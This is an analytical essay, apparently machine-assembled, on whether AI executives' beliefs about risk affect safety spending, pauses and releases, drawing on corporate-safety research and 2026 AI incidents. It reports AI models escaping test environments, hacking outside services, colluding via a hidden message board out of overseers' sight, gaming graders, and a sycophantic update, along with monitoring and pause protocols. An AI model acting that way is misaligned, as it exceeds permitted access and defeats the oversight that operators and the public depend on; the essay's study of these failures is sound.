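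Researchers can look for the effect of beliefs by studying precautions that cost money but hardly slow a company down, such as better protection against model theft. A leader who fears the danger but feels trapped in a race should still pay for them, while one who thinks the danger is small has less reason to. A leader whose company would pay for little of the damage might also skip them, so the test works best when comparing companies with similar amounts to lose.

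Another way is to compare a company's safety spending before and after a change of chief executive, while its rivals and legal liabilities stay the same. Even then, the board may have chosen the new chief executive because it had already decided to spend less.

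## What happened to safety under optimistic leaders in other industries?

There are too few AI companies to compare safety under many different leaders. Researchers have made that comparison for large samples of listed American companies, using records of injuries and industrial accidents. Two of their studies reach opposite conclusions about overconfident chief executives.

### More injuries or fewer accidents

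Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives. They describe the link as robust in their summary but don't give its size there. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions and where employees left more often, and weaker where unions and corporate governance were stronger. Their analysis suggested that the causes were heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. Research of this kind relies on injury records that the US workplace safety regulator collected from individual workplaces, and the series is unavailable after 2011 (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021, *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*).

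In the working paper *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (2018, last revised 2021), Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found fewer accidents at companies with overconfident chief executives. They had 20,705 yearly observations of companies between 1994 and 2015 and mainly used measures of overconfidence based on stock options, including a version of Holder 67. By that measure, companies with overconfident chief executives had about 2.4 percent fewer accidents, and 4.4 percent fewer in accident-prone industries such as mining and manufacturing.

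The 2.4 percent refers to one plus the number of accidents, a common way to include companies that had none. For a company with the sample's average of 0.29 accidents a year, it works out to about one fewer accident every 33 years. Another model in the same paper, designed for counts of events, implies about 55 percent fewer accidents. Both models estimate fewer accidents, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the method.

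The two studies may disagree because they count different things. A company with thousands of employees would normally record far more than 0.29 injuries a year, so Banerjee and colleagues must be counting something rarer. They say their data come from "the right to knowledge act", which probably means the US law that makes companies disclose hazardous chemicals and accidental releases. A leader who replaced old pipes but also made everyone work faster could reduce chemical leaks while increasing back injuries.

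Another possible reason is rising share prices, which can make a leader look overconfident on the option-based measure. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that injury rates fall when a company's cash flow unexpectedly improves, so success could make the same leader look both overconfident and safe. Banerjee and colleagues also found about 6 percent fewer accidents, on the same scale, after an overconfident chief executive replaced one who wasn't, but success could explain that result too. Success is a less obvious explanation for Chen and colleagues' result, although fast-growing companies may also overwork people and hire many beginners.

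Other research tends to support Chen and colleagues. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of 80 academic studies, links overconfidence and a focus on short-term results to more injuries. But the reviewers did not assess the quality of the individual studies, and only some of the 80 concern overconfidence.

A chief executive's early life is better evidence in one respect, because the company's share price can't have affected it. Companies whose chief executives had lived through natural disasters in their formative years had almost 24 percent fewer work-related injuries, according to Safety Solutions' *Do early-life natural disaster experiences shape safer workplaces?* These leaders may expect more accidents than their peers do, or they may care more about the people who get hurt.

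The researchers agree more about when a leader's outlook affects safety. The injuries that Chen and colleagues found were less common where unions were strong, and the benefit that Banerjee and colleagues found disappeared there. The difference associated with early disasters was also larger where unions were weaker and the chief executive was more powerful. A leader's outlook therefore seems to matter most, for better or worse, when few other people can insist on safety. Few AI researchers belong to unions, and a handful of executives make the main release decisions at AI companies, so AI leaders' outlook may matter more than that of most leaders.

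### Old machines and new models

Banerjee and colleagues attribute their result to investment. Overconfident leaders overrate what new equipment and research will earn, so they keep spending when money is short. Newer machines break down less often and have better safeguards, so workers benefit from spending that was meant to increase profits. Consistent with this, the difference in accidents appeared at companies that were short of cash but not at those with the most cash, where cautious leaders could also afford to invest.

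The paper's figures make this explanation doubtful. Companies that spent more on capital had more accidents. Companies that spent more on research had fewer, but Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this is because they own less machinery that could fail. The 2.4 percent difference also already adjusts for both kinds of spending in the same year. Spending in earlier years could still explain it, and the paper's formal tests did attribute part of the difference to investment. Still, the evidence that companies with optimistic leaders had fewer accidents is stronger than the evidence about why.

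Even if the explanation is right for factories, it may not apply to AI. A company that buys a new press usually knows how the old one injured people and can choose a design that prevents those injuries. An AI developer replaces a model mainly because the next one can do more, and nobody yet knows all the ways the new one can fail. Heavy investment makes the product safer only if enough of it goes into safety work. An AI company that can raise billions of dollars also doesn't need an overconfident leader to keep investing.

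Chen and colleagues' explanation fits an AI company better. A tester given two days instead of two weeks to examine a model is much like a warehouse worker who has to pack boxes faster. But the warehouse worker mostly risks hurting his own back and can complain to a manager, while the tester's mistakes may hurt customers or strangers who have never heard of the test.

Leaders may not notice that they run an unsafe company. In a 2007 survey described by the trade magazine ISHN, 65.9 percent of 404 senior executives thought their company was safer than others in its industry, and 5.8 percent thought it was less safe. Most companies can be safer than average if a few are very dangerous, so the 65.9 percent were not necessarily all wrong. Nearly half of those surveyed were finance chiefs, who may rarely visit a factory floor. But the results are what we would expect if leaders overrate their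 companies' safety relative to others.

### Paid to take risks

Adam Wowak and two colleagues studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (Wowak, 2015) reports that companies were more likely to recall products if options had made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay over the previous two years.

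This finding is about incentives. Suppose a chief executive holds an option to buy a share for $100. A careful product launch would leave the share price at $105, while a rushed one would have an even chance of moving it to $130 or $70. Shareholders do better with the careful launch, because the rushed one leaves their shares worth $100 on average. But the option is worth $5 after the careful launch and $15 on average after the rushed one, because it pays $30 if the rushed launch succeeds and nothing if it fails. An executive who judged the odds accurately and cared only about the money would therefore rush the launch.

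Wowak and colleagues studied the stock options that boards granted, while the option-based measure used by Banerjee and colleagues looks at the options executives chose to keep. The link between grants and recalls also has possible innocent explanations. A company that looks hard for defects will find more of them, and boards may grant more options when they are planning riskier products.

Stock options made little difference to founders who still ran their companies. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting what they built than about a large payout. If so, option pay should be less worrying at OpenAI and Anthropic than at an AI developer with a hired chief executive. Founders' beliefs about safety would then matter more, because pay would influence their decisions less.

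Incentives can also make companies safer. In 2009 Delaware's highest court ruled that executives who aren't directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors. Shen and colleagues found that injury rates at the affected companies' workplaces then fell by about 8 to 11 percent compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. The ruling gave executives a personal reason to prevent accidents, without giving anyone evidence that accidents were more likely than they had thought.

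### Challenger

These statistics don't show what any particular leader believed about a danger. The investigation of the Challenger disaster gives better evidence of this. The space shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared how NASA's managers and engineers had judged the risk.

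Working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights, so even the engineers were slightly too optimistic.

Some engineers were less worried. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Being an engineer didn't guarantee a realistic estimate, and the consultant, who had neither built the engines nor managed the program, gave the highest one.

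Managers had better evidence available. The officer in charge of range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew. They argued that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

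The shuttle's 24 earlier safe flights were weak support for the managers, because even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 percent chance that 24 flights in a row would succeed. Hot gas had also eroded the seals on previous flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a test seal failed. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were never designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Similarly, a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, even if the bridge is still standing.

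Kroll and colleagues call this process the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. An AI company could fall into it if its models kept showing the same worrying behavior in tests and nothing bad happened after release.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?* describes a study of more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. The more overconfident they were, the less they learned from errors in their own earnings forecasts. The difference was larger for forecasts made long before the results, when it was easier to blame outside events. The article suggests that such leaders would also respond slowly to major accidents, but the study didn't test this.

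Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, opposed the launch because of the cold, and the company first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its managers then reversed that advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the engineers' continued opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

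The commission put much of the blame on managers further down. It found that as the joint problems grew worse, NASA played them down in briefings. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known about the danger and failed to tell senior shuttle officials.

The investigation didn't establish whether managers believed their figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman thought they might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for other people's benefit. In his conclusion, which Laboratorium (2003) reproduces, he also wrote that they may have "sincerely believed it to be true" because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

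### Uber

Uber was an AI developer when one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, but the software kept changing its classification of what was ahead. The employee meant to take over in an emergency was watching a video on her phone. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

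The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of test drivers as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The board also faulted Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

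Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one. According to Fortune (2019), the self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, waiting for better software would probably have saved her life.

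Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, also warned executives and lawyers by email that the test cars were routinely getting into accidents. The Information published the email later that year. The email shows that at least one experienced employee was much more worried than Uber's decisions suggest its leaders were.

But the NTSB's findings do not include an executive's estimate of the chance of a fatal crash. Uber's risk assessment was so poor that its executives may never have made one. They could have decided against a second person in the car because they thought the software was nearly ready, or because they knew the danger but wanted to save money. The investigators showed that Uber managed the risk badly, but not which of these reasons its leaders had.

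### Cruise

Fortune's article describes Cruise as a more careful rival that kept two people in each test car. By 2023, Cruise was carrying passengers in San Francisco with no staff in the car. That July, it claimed in newspaper advertisements that humans are terrible drivers.

Kyle Vogt lost his job as chief executive of Cruise over a crash in October 2023. One of the company's driverless cars hit a pedestrian, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with the authorities after the crash, and published the firm's report in January 2024.

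The lawyers interviewed 88 people. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day, but that Cruise's representatives did not clearly tell the officials about it. The representatives tried to play a video of the crash and relied on it to show what had happened, but in some meetings a bad internet connection interrupted it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They described leaders as preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision.

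The lawyers didn't find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. But Cruise was their client, and in November 2024 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. The law firm mainly examined what happened after the crash. Its report is good evidence that leaders cared too much about the company's image, but it doesn't show that they had overrated the cars' safety beforehand or that Cruise's engineers had disagreed with them.

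### Successes for comparison

Challenger, Uber and Cruise drew inquiries because something went wrong, so they can't show how often optimism ends badly. Suppose 100 companies rush their products and each has a 6 percent chance of a fatal accident, while another 100 take their time and each has a 2 percent chance. If investigators report on every company that has a fatal accident, they will cover six hasty companies and two careful ones on average. Three-quarters of those reports would describe haste, although 94 percent of the hasty companies had no fatal accident.

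NASA's bold decision to send three astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8 in December 1968 succeeded. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, and engines had failed on the rocket's previous flight. Engineers had studied those failures and worked on fixes, a stronger response than NASA made to the eroding seals before Challenger. But the safe return doesn't prove that the risk was small, and if the crew had died, an inquiry would probably have called the same decision reckless.

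Among self-driving companies, Waymo is the cautious comparison. It began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. Its researchers later compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers and found that its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is the company's own analysis, but it covers far more driverless miles than Uber or Cruise ever drove.

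Waymo was cautious even though Google's leaders were optimistic about self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years, but almost no one could by 2017. Google's leaders still waited until they thought the cars were ready. Google could also afford to wait, so it is hard to tell how much of Waymo's caution came from its leaders' beliefs and how much from its parent's profits.

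## Do leaders' beliefs show in what AI companies spend and release?

If a leader's beliefs about danger affect what an AI company does, those beliefs should show in its safety budget and in which models it delays or withholds. Companies publish few figures on either, but outsiders can compare one well-known promise about computing power with reports of what happened.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured as of that July.

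Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, spreading its work across the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work in reporting that the team never came close to getting 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

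Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer response, he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work as models became more capable, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. In the passages Axios quotes, they don't say how much computing power the team had received.

OpenAI's pledge could mean very different amounts of computing power, so it is hard to say how far the company fell short. Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units in the first year and that this amount tripled each year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. If the team got a fifth of the original capacity every year, it would receive 80 units, or 2 percent of the total. If it got a fifth of everything, it would receive 800. The promise covered only what OpenAI had already secured, which favors the smaller figure. If Fortune's sources were right, the company's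 leaders refused to provide even that much.

This could be a sign of growing optimism. Altman's public statements about the danger became calmer in the same period, and a leader who thought the problem was less urgent would give it fewer chips. But ChatGPT had also become a huge success, and chips given to the team couldn't be used to serve customers or train the next model. Keeping the promise now meant giving up much more, so a leader whose beliefs hadn't changed might also break it.

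### What counts as safety spending

Anthropic has published one of the few recent figures. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received 6 percent of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety work's share was 12 percent for research and development driven by AI.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If the sample week was typical and all of the $5.93 billion counts as research and development, about $360 million of computing power went to safety in those six months. That is about 4 percent of the computing bill and 2 percent of revenue.

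The figure leaves out salaries, and some safety research needs many people and few chips. That may be why the figure seems low for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. Anthropic didn't disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its share offering, but it warned investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

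OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's best recent figure. It estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which was also 20 percent. If those models used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring them would use another 2 percent of the total.

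Counting staff is no easier. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei announced in November that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety projects. The revenue figures in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* imply that the company has roughly 5,000 to 6,000 employees, so each move involved 2 or 3 percent of them.

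Only some of this work is aimed at preventing a catastrophe. Reliability includes keeping Claude running, which customers would pay for anyway, and security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public. The April move was also temporary. Teams could return to their old jobs once they met certain targets, and most had done so by early summer.

OpenAI lost several senior safety people in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company denied reports that it had dissolved its Preparedness team. It said the research leaders in areas such as cybersecurity and biology all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). The reports and the denial could both be partly true, since OpenAI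 could have dissolved the team but kept its staff. Neither shows whether OpenAI was spending more or less on safety work.

Elon Musk's warnings about AI haven't made xAI stand out for caution. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission, and xAI published a report the following month. Musk's estimate of the risk is close to Amodei's, so xAI's and Anthropic's safety practices must differ for some other reason, such as different beliefs about what reduces the risk.

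### A launch despite doubts

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too flattering. The new version endorsed users' doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test before the launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

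The user trial was poor evidence on whether the update was too flattering, because people like flattery. Suppose the chance that it was too flattering was 10 percent before the trial. If users would prefer a flattering update 90 percent of the time and a sound one 60 percent of the time, a successful trial should have raised that chance to about 14 percent. OpenAI treated the trial as a reason to discount the testers' doubts, when it should have made those doubts slightly more worrying.

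Someone at OpenAI wrongly believed the update was ready, but it is not clear who. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the people who approved the update. Altman conceded within days that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", but this doesn't show what he thought before the launch or whether anyone asked him. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems like this even when the metrics looked good.

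### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not publicly release its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him.

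Anthropic had already given up a little time on the same model. In February it discarded three days of training because an early version, Mythos Preview, was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of the tasks. Some human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, so at least some employees were more optimistic than the evidence justified.

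OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra in August. On August 7, it determined from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and it voluntarily told the White House about the planned delay (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). By September 11, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

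Neither company has published a record of who argued for what. Under the companies' own rules, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have decided about Mythos, and OpenAI's leadership would have decided about Astra after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The leaders of both companies had much better evidence than the people who approved the GPT-4o update. Testers can demonstrate that a model can break into a computer system, while an impression that a chatbot seems "off" is easy to dismiss. A skilled hacking model could also do much more harm. A leader whose outlook stayed the same might therefore have released the GPT-4o update and delayed Astra.

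The companies' rules on pausing also don't match their leaders' stated fears very well. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but withdrew this commitment in February 2026. OpenAI, whose chief executive had mostly sounded calmer than Amodei, kept a similar rule and used it in August. But a leader can accept Anthropic's argument against one company pausing by itself and still be very frightened of AI.

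### The July incident

The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that watching agents' records closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

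OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered most dangerous, such as its largest training runs and the models its own employees used, but not every run in which a model could use tools. This is unusually direct evidence of a belief affecting safety spending, because the company chose what to monitor based on a mistaken view of where the danger was.

Anthropic made much the same mistake. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside partner. The partner had accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits that its security drive that spring had missed such tests. In a later assessment, it conceded that its checks before release hadn't revealed the risk of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic's leaders were among the most worried in the industry, but their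 general worry didn't lead them to check tests run by outside partners.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and staff must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier parts of some training for several weeks. It had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

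OpenAI said the new measures had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, but did not give a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported as $6.7 billion. The delay to the largest training run probably cost much more, but only OpenAI can estimate how much.

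When Altman announced the pause, he also wrote that OpenAI was "optimistic about the alignment work we are doing", according to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. He may well have been sincere about both the pause and the optimism. Someone who thinks a problem can be solved has a good reason to take time to solve it, whereas a fatalist might see no point in stopping.

### The calls to slow down

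In the week of September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could slow its development, perhaps together with other developers, though some of them might not agree (The Business Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (reprinted in Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

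*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense when others proposed one in 2023. Models then were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in serious ways, so researchers had less to learn from studying them. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*) and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So he changed his mind partly about how useful extra time would be, not only about how dangerous AI is. A leader could come to support a slowdown for the same reason without raising their estimate of the risk.

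Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly backed Amodei, although they favored different measures. Amodei wanted independent evaluators working permanently inside each company, then common limits among democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that included China. Altman also promised to admit such evaluators. Musk had suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, and Hassabis wanted an industry-wide body to set standards. Amodei said he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models.

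The September statements can't have caused the main changes at either company, because the changes came first. Anthropic had moved its 150 engineers in April, and the pauses were in July and August. But the leaders may have changed their minds privately before they said so in public.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out that this followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. It isn't clear that the launch was hypocritical, though it looks that way. Anthropic had presumably done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared, and withholding a finished model would have done little to slow the development of later ones. But the company told investors in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, which is hard to reconcile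 with slowing down unless rivals do too.

OpenAI paused again that month after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, the Chinese news site Qianlong reports. The company stopped training and testing its newest generation of models and decided to abandon the training run involved. ChatGPT and its developer service kept running as usual.

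This second pause is better evidence of a change in conduct than the first, because OpenAI stopped even though it considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. The new monitoring also seems to have made a difference, since the July agents had worked together for months without anyone at the company noticing their message board.

Anthropic disclosed its largest delay in October, in the public filing for its share offering. It had postponed the first stage of a new model's training for more than a month to protect the model from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. On November 9 it released two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and its shares began trading ten days later.

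On November 30, Amodei announced that the next model's training would start in January instead of November. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research to make later models more capable, though it could use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. He asked lawmakers to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

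Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. But he had also written that the world might need an extra year or two, and it would take eight or nine six-week delays to gain one year.

### What critics think of the slowdown

Tech Trenches, which treats the October and November delays as one, doubts that outsiders can know much about the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start training. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But it points out that only a future training run was delayed, and the products customers were waiting for still came out.

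Online commenters quoted by Yicai had similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause. Some thought it might be marketing, and one suggested that companies could start citing safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a failed run. Yicai also reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. That gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible but a stronger reason to train better models quickly, so its finances don't clearly support the commenters' doubts.

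In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will give evaluators access but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic adopted the January delay and the 14-day wait without waiting for its rivals, which is some evidence against his first conclusion. Both measures are small, though, so he could still be right about larger ones.

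The critics have a stronger argument about incentives. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, at an assumed price of $74. They had good reason to want investors to see the company as careful but still growing fast, and releasing products while delaying a distant training run gives that impression. But a sincere leader might do the same if the main danger came from future models.

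Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman in 2023, was more positive. She called OpenAI's August pause a good sign and argued that the point of slowing down is to allow "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. On her view, a two-week pause could be long enough if the safeguards were ready by then. Outsiders would need to see the safeguards to judge whether they were ready.

Leaders who wanted a longer pause also faced obstacles outside their companies. Two people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down (article republished in The Irish Times). Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook". A leader who sincerely wanted everyone to stop for a year might therefore have done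 no more than Altman and Amodei did.

### What moved the companies

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed slowing down, but the pauses that became public were at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other people's systems. Musk and Hassabis don't seem to have announced anything similar, and Musk's SpaceX had been increasing its spending on AI. Four leaders are too few to prove much, but in this group a serious incident was a better predictor of a pause than a leader's support for slowing down.

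A pause straight after an embarrassing incident is weak evidence of what a leader believes, because almost any leader would order one. Suppose a chief executive is equally likely to be worried or unworried about catastrophe. If a worried one would pause after a public hack 95 percent of the time, and an unworried one 80 percent, a pause should raise our confidence that this one is worried only from 50 to 54 percent. A training delay without any incident would be stronger evidence if a worried leader would order one 30 percent of the time and an unworried one 5 percent. It should then raise our confidence from 50 to 86 percent.

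By this reasoning, Anthropic's postponed training run is better evidence about its leaders' beliefs than anything either company did in August. But Anthropic delayed the run partly to protect the model and its trade secrets from theft, which an unworried leader would also want to do. If an unworried leader would have delayed 20 percent of the time for that reason, our confidence should rise only to 60 percent.

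Many other things changed in the same few months. Models became much better at hacking, and employees signed petitions and resigned. Both companies prepared to sell shares, and OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it turned away customers. Any of these could have affected what the companies did, and most could also have affected what their leaders believed. To isolate the effect of leaders' beliefs, researchers would need a company whose leader became more worried while little else changed, and there was no such company in 2026.

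Testing whether leaders' beliefs affect safety decisions would also require better records. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Anthropic's score fits the idea that worried leaders write stricter rules, but the researchers did not assess whether companies followed their rules.

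By early September, OpenAI had published an independent review of its July incident by the nonprofit METR, and Anthropic was planning one with the same group, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Such reviews explain incidents after they happen. But to check whether and why a company delayed a training run, the outside evaluators both companies have promised to admit would have to record each run's planned start in advance, along with the reasons for any change.

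## What limits the damage a mistaken leader can do?

An AI company can't be sure its leader is right about danger, but it can reduce the chance that one person's mistake leads it to deploy an unsafe model. The best remedy depends on what goes wrong. For example, a stronger board can stop a leader who overrates a plan, but it can't act on a warning it never receives.

### Independent directors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act and related stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee. Because the rules were mandatory, researchers can study stricter oversight at companies that didn't choose it.

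In *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014) measured chief executives' confidence by how profitable their unexercised options were, using about 22,000 yearly observations of American companies between 1992 and 2012. (Two of them also worked on the study of industrial accidents described earlier.) Before the act, more confident leaders spent more on buildings and equipment than others in their industry. Afterwards, about three-quarters of that difference disappeared. Their companies also became less risky and more valuable compared with other companies, and their acquisitions turned out better in the long run.

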